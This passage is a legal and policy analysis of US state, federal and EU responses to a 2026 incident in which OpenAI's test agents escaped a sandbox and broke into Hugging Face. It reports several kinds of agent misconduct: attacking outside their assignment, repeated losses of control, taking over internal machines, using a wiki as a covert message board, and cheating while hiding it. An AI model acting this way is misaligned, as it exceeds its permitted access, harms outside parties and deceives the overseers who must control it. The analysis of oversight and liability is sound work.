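One way around this is to attribute the agents' aims to the company. Above the Law cites a Stanford white paper in which Daniel Gervais and John Nay argue that legal intent should depend on how an actor functions, not on whether it has a mind. The agents would probably pass that test, since their written reasoning shows them planning the attack and recognizing it as outside their assignment. But a court would still need a rule that makes OpenAI responsible for the agents' intent, and no court has adopted one for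 the CFAA.

Another approach relies on recklessness, which means knowing of a serious risk and ignoring it. *AI Gone Rogue*, a legal alert from the firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), cites a section of the act that punishes anyone who accesses a computer without authorization and "recklessly causes damage". According to the alert, a prosecutor could plausibly argue that OpenAI was reckless to run a skilled hacking model with its safeguards off and a path to the internet.

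This argument overlooks that "recklessly" in that section applies to the damage, while the access itself must still be intentional. The section fits a burglar who carelessly knocks over a lamp, but it is much harder to apply to someone whose badly trained dog gets into the neighbor's house. Congress deliberately required a high level of intent in 1986, when it changed the wording for several offenses from "knowingly" to "intentionally", partly to protect people who got into someone else's files by mistake.

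The two precedents that Cohen and colleagues discuss are of limited use here because both involve defendants who deliberately sent code to other people's computers, whereas OpenAI's staff built a sandbox, though a leaky one, to keep their agents away from them. In 1991 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a graduate student whose self-copying program had spread across and disrupted university, government and military computers. Morris did not steer the program after releasing it or mean to do so much damage, but he had written it to get into other people's computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court let a lawsuit go ahead over a remote software update that Porsche had sent on purpose and that had damaged a car's system.

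Evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen the breach is stronger. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* notes that the research paper behind the ExploitGym test, co-written by OpenAI researchers, warned of similar behavior in May. In that research, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 targets, but 90 didn't count because it had used a different flaw from the one assigned. Finding another flaw inside a test is very different from attacking an outside company. OpenAI's own timeline is more damaging, because its staff knew by late May that some agents had reached the internet.

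Knowing about that risk might make OpenAI negligent or even reckless, but it doesn't amount to intending the attack. Prosecutors would have a better case if they found a message showing that someone expected the agents to break into outside systems and chose to let them. No such message is public, but a grand jury could look for one.

Above the Law concluded that OpenAI and its staff had "a very good case" that they were not criminally responsible. Turning off safeguards is standard practice when a developer measures a model's hacking skills, and the sandbox showed that OpenAI meant to contain the model. The article appeared in July, before OpenAI disclosed the May escapes or the June 27 alert. Its view that the test was not criminally reckless therefore deserves less weight now, but its point about intent still holds.

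### Paul Ohm's proposal and its critics

Paul Ohm, the Georgetown law professor who testified to the Senate on September 30, pointed to the same problem. Liu reported him as saying that autonomous systems raise difficult questions for criminal statutes that traditionally depend on proving human intent. This was part of his argument for strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness.

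One reply is the FTC official's claim that existing laws are enough. Cohen and colleagues partly support it because they think companies already face a real risk of criminal and civil liability. But their firm sells advice on that risk, and private lawsuits under the act also require a violation, so victims would face the same problem with intent. The claim is more convincing for civil law, where Ohm himself thought negligence and consumer protection claims might succeed.

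Another objection is that Ohm's proposal would miss the Hugging Face breach, which prompted the hearing. The proposal covers only injury, death and damage to critical infrastructure. The breach injured nobody, and a company that hosts AI models is not obviously critical infrastructure. Hawley's broader version, "if you break it, you pay for it", would cover the breach, but it might also make developers more reluctant to run dangerous tests, including useful ones that reveal what a model can do before its release.

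Strict liability would also do little to explain an incident. Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI's agents caused its losses, which OpenAI has already admitted, but would not have to show how OpenAI's staff handled the warnings. OpenAI could pay and end the case. A negligence case would make lawyers ask who knew what, though a settlement could end that early too.

Another possibility, which Mishcon de Reya raised while discussing Britain's 1990 computer crime law, is to make it an offense to recklessly or negligently release a system capable of serious cyber harm. This would fit the facts better than the CFAA does, because prosecutors would focus on the developer's decisions and would not need to prove that anyone wanted the attack.

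### Is there a federal criminal investigation?

No federal agency had publicly confirmed a criminal investigation of the Hugging Face incident by early December. Combs reported that the FBI, which Hugging Face had contacted, declined to comment in July. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to the public broadcaster KQED. A company might do that as a witness, a victim or a suspect, and OpenAI could have been all three.

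Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. In September, Trump suggested in a Fox News interview that the government would quickly refer any violations to the Justice Department, according to Yang. The order can raise a case's priority, but prosecutors must still prove every element of the offense.

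Public silence is weak evidence that no investigation exists, since prosecutors rarely confirm investigations and grand juries work in secret. If prosecutors decide not to charge anyone, the public may never see what they found.

### The Securities and Exchange Commission

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigates companies that may have misled investors. It can act even when a company's shares are not publicly traded, as it did against the blood-testing company Theranos in 2018. Its staff can begin with voluntary questions but need a formal order of investigation to issue subpoenas. To win most fraud cases, the SEC must show that a false or misleading statement would have mattered to a reasonable investor, and that the company was at least careless in making it.

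*The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2024 that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was examining whether OpenAI had misled its investors, after the board briefly removed chief executive Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid". The SEC has announced no findings or charges. Its public AI cases have mostly involved smaller firms that exaggerated their use of the technology, such as two investment advisers that paid a combined $400,000 in penalties in 2024.

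Anthropic's public share sale in the fall gave the SEC more to examine. In its filings for the sale, the company warned that the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, as Curi reported. It also expected to continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. If a company describes its safety incidents as minor in its filings but as serious in internal messages, the SEC has a familiar kind of case to bring.

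Public companies must also report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. But this rule concerns threats to a company's own systems and data, so an agent that breaks into somebody else's servers might not trigger it.

### The June 2026 export-control order

The Commerce Department has used the strongest power of any agency discussed here. On June 12, before the Hugging Face breach, it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 article on the legal analysis site Lawfare. Anthropic restored the models on July 1.

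Export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology away from foreign rivals. Under a 2018 law, the Commerce Department can require a company to get a license before it sends certain technology abroad or shares it with a foreigner inside the United States. The department can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, as it did with the chipmaker Nvidia in 2022. A widely available AI model has users in many countries, and its developer cannot easily check every user's nationality, so a license requirement can work much like an order to take the model down.

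Anthropic lost the use of its best products for 19 days, and the department held no public hearing and published no findings before it acted. The 2018 law exempts most export-control decisions from the usual rules that let companies comment on an agency's plans and challenge them in court. The FTC, by contrast, has to prove its case if a company objects.

An earlier Lawfare article cites Alan Rozenshtein, a Lawfare editor, who argued that export controls already work as a "de facto kill switch" for advanced AI models, with serious due-process problems. The government's best defense is that it may have to act quickly. If officials believe a model could help a foreign attacker next week, they can't wait a year for an investigation, and some of their evidence may be secret. But an emergency only explains why the fact-finding comes later. Without a public account of the danger afterward, outsiders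 can't judge whether the order was necessary, and other developers can't learn what to avoid.

### The voluntary testing center

The Commerce Department also runs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. CAISI has the technical knowledge that an AI investigation needs, but it can't compel anything, so it relies on developers agreeing to give it access. In 2025 it found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

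OpenAI had an obvious reason to cooperate with CAISI, since it got free help with its product. A developer has less reason to invite CAISI in after an embarrassing incident. The center could still help an agency that has subpoena power, because CAISI's staff could explain the records that the agency obtained.

### The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps organizations prevent cyberattacks and recover from them. Most of this help is voluntary. CISA can order civilian federal agencies, but not private companies, to fix their systems. It can also subpoena internet providers to find out who owns a vulnerable device, so that it can warn the owner.

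A 2022 law will require companies in critical sectors to report major cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, and will let the agency subpoena those that don't. CISA missed an October 2025 deadline for the rule needed to put these requirements into effect. Under the law, the organization that suffers an attack must report it. Hugging Face might therefore have to report a breach like the one in July, but OpenAI would have to report only what its agents did to OpenAI itself.

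CISA also has fewer people for the work. The House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) say it has lost more than 1,000 staff since early 2025. They oppose the administration, but news organizations have reported similar losses, roughly a third of the agency. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that studied major cyberattacks for the department, lost all its members in January 2025.

### The missing duty

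No federal agency has a general duty to find out why AI incidents happen. Some must investigate certain kinds of accident whatever the cause, so if an AI system crashed an airliner, the National Transportation Safety Board would have to explain why. But no agency has to investigate when an AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a company's servers. The FTC, the Justice Department and the SEC may each look into it if they suspect a violation of the laws they enforce, and may stop once they have enough evidence for a case or decide there isn't one.

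In October the White House moved toward requiring incident reports. After Anthropic's unauthorized use of government websites, the Super Intelligence Force, a new body that Ferguson co-chairs, responded by announcing that all AI companies must immediately give notice of incidents and fix them. Curi identified no statute behind this mandate, and the president generally needs one to bind private companies. Even if companies report their incidents, nobody in government would have to establish the causes.

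As reported, none of three bills proposed after the breach would assign anyone to find out why AI agents escaped. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large AI companies to report incidents and let Homeland Security order them to slow down or shut off dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled* (2026). A second bill would make developers submit their most powerful models to security auditors accredited by the Commerce Department, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, a news story posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. These auditors might catch a badly isolated package server before the next test. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a Commerce agency write security guidelines for AI agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026).

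## What have the states done?

By early December 2026, Alabama, Delaware and California had each subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, and California had sued the company. No federal agency had publicly gone as far. California's suit rests on two broad laws that long predate modern AI. The state's AI safety law, SB 53, did not require OpenAI to report the breach.

### Why the states moved first

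Alabama issued its subpoena on August 20, almost eight weeks before the FTC sent its demands. Every state has a consumer-protection law that resembles the FTC Act, and attorneys general can generally use it to subpoena a company before suing. Because they are looking for deceptive or unfair business practices, they don't have to decide whether an AI agent can intend a crime. A state attorney general can also act alone, while FTC commissioners must pass a resolution before the agency can compel anything. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, which gives those officials another reason to act quickly and visibly.

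The states had also prepared. In February 2025, the national association of attorneys general published an analysis of how existing state laws apply to AI products, according to The Innovation Attorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*. The analysis identified consumer-protection, children's privacy and data-protection laws as the main tools. On June 12, 2026, weeks before the breach, a coalition of states subpoenaed OpenAI over how ChatGPT treats its users. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* called this the first major investigation of a chatbot's behavior rather than its use of data. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" with the states, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). OpenAI later gave much the same answer about the FTC's demands and California's lawsuit.

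General laws also have a political advantage. A consumer-protection law is harder for the federal government to challenge than an AI law because it applies to businesses generally, not only to AI companies. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate advanced AI. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

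The states may be less far ahead of the FTC than the dates suggest. Alabama announced its subpoena within four days, while the FTC keeps its investigations confidential and says it had been looking at AI companies since the summer.

### Alabama's subpoena

In their August 3 letter, the 15 Republican attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records. They also asked it to stop all tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it showed that it could run them safely. The letter could not legally compel OpenAI to do either, though the Iowa Attorney General's Office warned that a court could penalize the company for losing evidence if the dispute led to a lawsuit. Steve Marshall of Alabama, who had signed the letter, issued legal demands covering much of the list of records 17 days later.

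The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) has 16 requests, with answers due on September 14. The requests cover who took part in the testing, what safety measures OpenAI used, how it discovered the breach, and what harm anyone suffered. When he announced the subpoena, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) said he wanted to know whether OpenAI had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act.

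The most useful part of the subpoena may be the attached affidavit, in which someone at OpenAI must swear that the company searched diligently, that its answers are complete and not misleading, and that it withheld only legally privileged material, which it must list. OpenAI gave House Democrats no such assurance in August, when it reportedly failed to mention that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring. Alabama asked for every document about any employee's concern over model testing. If the two employees' warnings exist in writing, OpenAI would have to produce them or list them as privileged.

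Marshall may have asked for too much. He demanded all documents "relating to" the breach or the testing behind it, and defined that phrase to cover anything relevant "in any way". OpenAI launched thousands of agents, so the logs alone could overwhelm a state consumer office. Companies usually negotiate narrower demands. If talks failed, Alabama would need a court to enforce its subpoena against a company in San Francisco, possibly with help from a California judge. The state would also have to connect a break-in at another technology company to the deception of consumers in Alabama.

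Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* reports that OpenAI said it was conducting its own review and would give the authorities a technical report. OpenAI published that report two days after Marshall's announcement, but publishing a report does not satisfy a subpoena. As far as news coverage shows, Alabama had announced no findings by early December.

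### Delaware's hold on OpenAI's structure

*Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on November 2 that Delaware's Department of Justice had also served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. Delaware has authority over OpenAI that Alabama lacks, because OpenAI started as a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware and based in California. Attorneys general oversee charities to make sure they serve their stated purpose, so Delaware and California both had to review OpenAI's plan to restructure its business.

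They let the plan go ahead in October 2025 after OpenAI made safety commitments. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business, OpenAI Group. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a model's release, and on safety questions the directors of the business must put OpenAI's mission ahead of shareholders' profits.

Delaware can therefore ask whether OpenAI has kept the promises it made to win approval. The committee oversaw OpenAI's investigation of the breach, but outsiders don't know whether anyone told it about the warnings in May and June. If nobody did, Delaware could argue that the safeguard did little in practice. This is a guess, since the state has released few details about its inquiry. A finding that the arrangement had failed would also reflect badly on the Delaware officials who accepted it.

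### California's complaint

California had the same role in the restructuring, but it sued under laws that apply to any business. Its investigation was publicly known by early September. Attorney General Rob Bonta then served a subpoena, which he announced in California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He dates it to September 30 in the complaint, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). Bonta sued 47 days later, on November 16, naming the Foundation, OpenAI Group and 100 unnamed "Does", placeholders that would let the state add other companies or people later.

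One of the state's two claims is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, the company's published safety policy, according to Headwaters Wire. To win on deception, Bonta would have to identify the assurances and show that they were likely to mislead people, but he would not have to prove that any particular customer relied on them.

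The other claim is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, which in California means something that substantially and unreasonably interferes with the health, comfort or property of a considerable number of people. A classic example is a factory that pollutes a town's air. States and cities have extended the concept to products, with mixed results. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint they knew was dangerous, and they later settled for $305 million. In 2021 a California judge rejected a similar claim against opioid manufacturers.

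The attack on Hugging Face was over by the time California sued and had mainly harmed a few companies, whereas lead paint was still on people's walls when the court ruled in that case. Bonta argues that the danger continues because OpenAI keeps testing powerful models without adequate controls. The state fears that agents could interfere with power grids, hospitals and banks, according to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. A judge would have to treat the risk of another escape as a present interference with the public's rights. Nuisance therefore looks like the weaker claim, though each disclosure of another incident helps it.

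### What California wants from the court

California is seeking an injunction, which is an order to stop the conduct, and "abatement", which would require OpenAI to remove the danger. It also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and each defendant to pay up to $2,500 per violation. Barmann mentions monetary damages as well, but the complaint's title lists only abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief. The state is not suing to compensate Hugging Face.

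The size of the penalty depends on what a judge counts as a violation. If the judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If the judge instead counted each misleading statement that reached a customer, and a million Californians received one, the maximum would be $2.5 billion for each defendant. Courts have accepted large counts before. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, under this law and a related one on false advertising.

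An injunction changing how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than money, because only a court could lift it, whereas OpenAI can end a voluntary pause when it likes. The state alleges that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on September 25 and resumed on October 1, according to Headwaters Wire. But House Democrats asked OpenAI in a letter on October 29 to keep a pause in place, so the company may have paused more than once.

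### The figure of 80

The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control. Bonta's figure in his press release was "at least 80".

This is better evidence than an anonymous tip, because the state attributes it to OpenAI and the company's quoted response does not dispute it. But the public has only Bonta's description of what OpenAI told his office. The state does not list the incidents or define "lost control" in the complaint's introduction. OpenAI may have used a different term, since its spokesperson called such behavior "misalignment". The 80 incidents could include agents that briefly reached a forbidden website as well as agents that broke into servers. One incident could involve a single agent or, as in July, hundreds.

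Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) reported that, according to the suit, OpenAI had disclosed only 28 of the incidents. This detail is less certain, because Focal News is a small local site and the state does not give the number in its introduction. But it fits the state's broader complaint that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. A dated list of all 80, with a sentence on what each agent did, would be more informative than the total, and OpenAI could publish one without waiting for a trial.

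### Did OpenAI obstruct the investigation?

Bonta says OpenAI "thwarted" his inquiry. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state says it received public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, OpenAI gave California's investigators little about its internal decisions, including the June 27 decision to let the test continue.

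The accusation is harder to judge because of its timing. Companies often need months to answer a broad demand, as the FTC found in its study of companion chatbots, so OpenAI could argue that it was still collecting records when the state sued. California could have just asked a judge to enforce the subpoena. Suing instead allows the state to question OpenAI's staff under oath, and a judge can punish the company if it withholds evidence.

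OpenAI has replied that the suit singles it out for an industry-wide problem. Barmann reported that company spokesperson Drew Pusateri also said it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's Office and would continue to do so.

OpenAI is right that other companies have the same problem. Anthropic's models also broke into other organizations, and Meta disclosed a similar breakout. According to Johnson, METR has testified that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. Common practice would not excuse OpenAI by itself, but it could still help the company argue that its precautions were reasonable. It would not help much against the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI told the public. OpenAI's claim to have cooperated is easier to check, since a judge can compare the subpoena with what the company produced.

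Much of the complaint remains unproven, though OpenAI has already conceded some important facts:

| Allegation | Public evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Both companies' accounts | Admitted |
| OpenAI missed earlier signs of escape | OpenAI's own timeline of May and June | Largely admitted; whether this broke the law is undecided |
| OpenAI misled people about its safeguards | Its public assurances, set against what happened | Unproven |
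| OpenAI lost control of agents over 80 times | The state's account of an admission | No public list |
| OpenAI thwarted the investigation | The state's description of what it received | Disputed |
| OpenAI's culture put growth before safety | Former employees' criticism and reported warnings | Unproven |

### Why SB 53 did not cover the breach

California's AI safety law applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines by the enormous amount of computing used to train them. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of incident:

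- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this results in death or bodily injury. Nobody is known to have taken OpenAI's weights in July, and nobody was hurt.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The breach matches the kind of conduct the law has in mind, because it defines catastrophic risk to include a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. But the risk must also meet the law's threshold of mass casualties or $1 billion in property damage, and a fall in a company's share value does not count, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.
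- A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI lost control, but again nobody was hurt.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke deception and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state concluded the breach did not meet the reporting threshold. Only the deception category leaves much room for argument. The agents tried to cheat and hide it, and the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But someone would still have to show that their deception had materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. One could argue that it had, because the agents were able to organize a large attack without being noticed. The law doesn't define how big an increase is enough, so a developer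 can easily decide that an incident falls short.

A developer that reaches this conclusion does not have to send the state its reasoning or anything else. Members of the public can also report incidents, so Hugging Face could have contacted the state itself.

### What a report would have added

A developer must report a qualifying incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours in an emergency. A large developer that fails to report, makes a prohibited false statement or violates its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty.

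According to the statute's text on CounselStack, the required report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer does not have to explain the cause. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests, and the state will publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027.

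A report under SB 53 would have given California little information about the July breach that OpenAI didn't soon make public. The company announced its responsibility the day after its staff made the connection, two weeks before a report would have been due. A reporting duty would have mattered more for the escapes in May, which OpenAI noticed at the time but did not disclose until August. If it had reported them within 15 days, officials would have known in June that OpenAI's agents could get onto the internet.

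### The Midas Project's complaint

A developer can break SB 53 by failing to follow its own published framework, even if no critical safety incident occurs. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had done this when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk. The group argued that under OpenAI's framework this rating required extra safeguards to prevent the model from acting against its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

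OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. It argued that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also act on its own over long periods, and acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. That defense exposes a weakness in SB 53. Companies write the promises that the state enforces against them, so vague promises are safer for them than precise ones. The attorney general has announced no penalty over the claim.

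According to the law firm ZwillGen, the law bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance with their frameworks. California's lawsuit makes similar accusations, but its title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute. Bonta may have preferred laws that courts already know well.

### Proposals to strengthen the law

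On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed before the law passed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI would define such an incident as conduct that could bypass an outside party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The table applies this definition and the current law to four events from 2026.

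| Event | SB 53 today | OpenAI's proposed definition |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face | Not reportable, according to the state | Covered |
| Access to non-public files in an Australian statistics service | Probably not reportable | Probably covered |
| Agents' takeover of machines on OpenAI's own network | Reportable only as deception | Not covered, because no outside party was attacked |
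| Agents' use of a German wiki as a message board | Reportable only as deception | Probably not covered |

The proposal would fix the most embarrassing gap, but it leaves out incidents that stay inside a developer's network, which outsiders are least likely to discover. OpenAI separately proposed stronger cybersecurity rules to stop models from getting around internal controls. Those rules might prevent some attacks, but officials would still need a rule requiring developers to report the ones that succeeded.

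State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that California should have kept his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required developers to report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in a way no user had requested and this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Agents that attack a company nobody told them to attack easily meet the first condition. Whether they meet the second could have been disputed in the same way as SB 53's deception category, so SB 1047 would have made a report more likely but not certain.

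Another criticism is that officials have no routine way to check what companies tell them. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Much of OpenAI's conduct came to light in roughly those ways in 2026.

Researchers assembled by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, were more hopeful. Their paper, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), defends the law's basic design, in which companies choose their own safety practices and disclose evidence that the government can check. It calls the law a "critical first step" but says California should build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. The contributors know the subject well,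 but several have since joined organizations with a stake in it, including one writer now at the Office of Emergency Services, another at Anthropic, and an adviser at OpenAI. The two groups disagree less than they seem to. Verification could work if California hired people to do it, but the law does not require regular outside checks.

### New York's shorter deadline

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it did not apply to the 2026 incidents. It will give large developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The 72 hours start when the developer learns of the incident or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one occurred. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

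The faster deadline may not bring in many more reports. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered models acting without a user's request, as SB 1047 had. Before the law took effect, the state amended it to follow California's definitions closely, so a breach like the one at Hugging Face would probably fall below New York's threshold too. Illinois has also passed a law with incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). If states keep copying California's definition, their laws will have the same gap.

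### Florida's criminal inquiry and civil suit

Florida has gone furthest in trying to hold individuals responsible, though over ChatGPT's conversations with users rather than the Hugging Face incident. In April 2026 Attorney General James Uthmeier announced that the state would subpoena OpenAI over the shooting at Florida State University, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. In the criminal investigation that followed, his office demanded a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT and charts of OpenAI's leadership on three dates, including the day of the shooting. Prosecutors would need such records to identify the employees responsible for ChatGPT at the time.

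Florida also filed a civil suit on June 1 against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT's safety and that the product aided mass shooters and encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves. Proving that a chatbot caused someone's violence is difficult. Florida's consumer law allows claims against executives who directed a deceptive practice or knowingly permitted it, according to The Innovation Attorney. California has so far named only the two OpenAI organizations, which may settle without any executive having to answer the claims personally.

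### The private lawsuit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in September under California's computer-access law, which lets the owner of a computer or data sue over unauthorized access that causes damage or loss. The group was not the victim of the breach, so OpenAI will probably argue that only Hugging Face or another affected company can bring the claim. The law also generally requires that someone "knowingly" accessed the computer, which raises the same problem of intent as the federal hacking statute. If the case survives those objections, the group could demand internal records and question OpenAI's staff under oath, even if no official opens an investigation.

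## How have the European Union and other governments responded?

The European Union has a law written for advanced AI models, which US investigators lack. It lets a single regulator, the European Commission, demand records, test a model, take it off the market and fine its developer. As of December 6, 2026, the Commission had demanded records from OpenAI and Anthropic but had not used its other powers on them. Lawyers disagree about whether the law covers the summer's incidents. Italy and Canada used other means to get changes from OpenAI within weeks of earlier incidents.

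### The AI Act's procedure

The investigative rules apply to general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The strictest duties apply to developers of models "with systemic risk", meaning models powerful enough that a failure could do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses systemic risk. Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026, about three weeks after the Hugging Face breach.

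| Step | Article | What happens | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 55 | The developer tells the AI Office about serious incidents "without undue delay" | Only the kinds of harm listed in the Act count |
| Request | 91 | The Commission demands documents or information | It must need them to assess compliance |
| Evaluation | 92 | The AI Office or outside experts test the model | Earlier answers must have been insufficient, unless the aim is to study a systemic risk |
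| Measures | 93 | The Commission tells the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Ordering risk reduction requires an evaluation first |
| Fine | 101 | The developer pays up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission must find intent or negligence |

Article 55, as reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's website, sets no deadline in days for a report, but the EU's Code of Practice does. The Code is a voluntary set of commitments that developers can use to show they comply, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. It allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. A report under the Code should also include a root cause analysis, which California's SB 53 does not require. To encourage reporting, the Commission has made clear that a report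 is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Act required a report of that incident but may not require one for future incidents. The Act's definition of a serious incident depends mostly on the harm done, so an agent's break-in at a company might not count if it does little damage. SB 53 has the same weakness, and its threshold for harm is much higher.

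Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a developer for the safety documents it must already keep, or for anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance. The Scientific Panel, independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also ask the Commission to send a request. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but according to the Commission's page on the article, the company remains fully responsible for any mistakes.

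Refusing to answer carries the same maximum fine as breaking the safety rules. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was reportedly about $13 billion, so a fine based on that year could reach roughly $390 million. The Commission would base the fine on revenue in the financial year before its decision, so a fine in 2027 could be much larger. It must also consider any commitments the company has made and, according to the European Commission page on fines, the gravity and duration of the violation.

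The evaluation power goes further than anything US agencies have publicly used on an AI developer. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, officials can demand access to a model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to test it. Testing would help officials learn what GPT-5.6 Sol can do now, but it would be less useful for explaining the July breach, because OpenAI says its own researchers can no longer use the research model behind most of the attack. For that, officials would need the logs and staff messages, which they could demand under Article 91.

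*Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Commission also reserves the right to interview company employees during investigations and has set up a confidential channel for whistleblowers. None of the five articles lets officials search a developer's offices, which the Commission can do in competition cases.

The European Commission's *Article 93* page shows that officials can tell a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative, but it does not list Article 55, which contains the safety duties. Before the Commission can demand new safeguards, it must evaluate the model and find "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The article sets no such condition for withdrawing a model, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". On a literal reading,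 the Commission could take a model off the market without meeting the conditions for demanding new safeguards, though a court would probably expect officials to try the milder step first.

Withdrawal from the market would also do little about a research model that nobody can buy. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, said that a developer can claim it has shut down one model and moved on to another. Pandit wanted regulators to specify which safeguards they could require, such as cutting off internet access until a developer fixes its safety problems.

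Many cases may end without a fine. If a developer in talks with the AI Office offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This could bring safer tests sooner than a long dispute would, but the article doesn't require the Commission to publish an account of what went wrong.

### The Commission's inquiries in 2026

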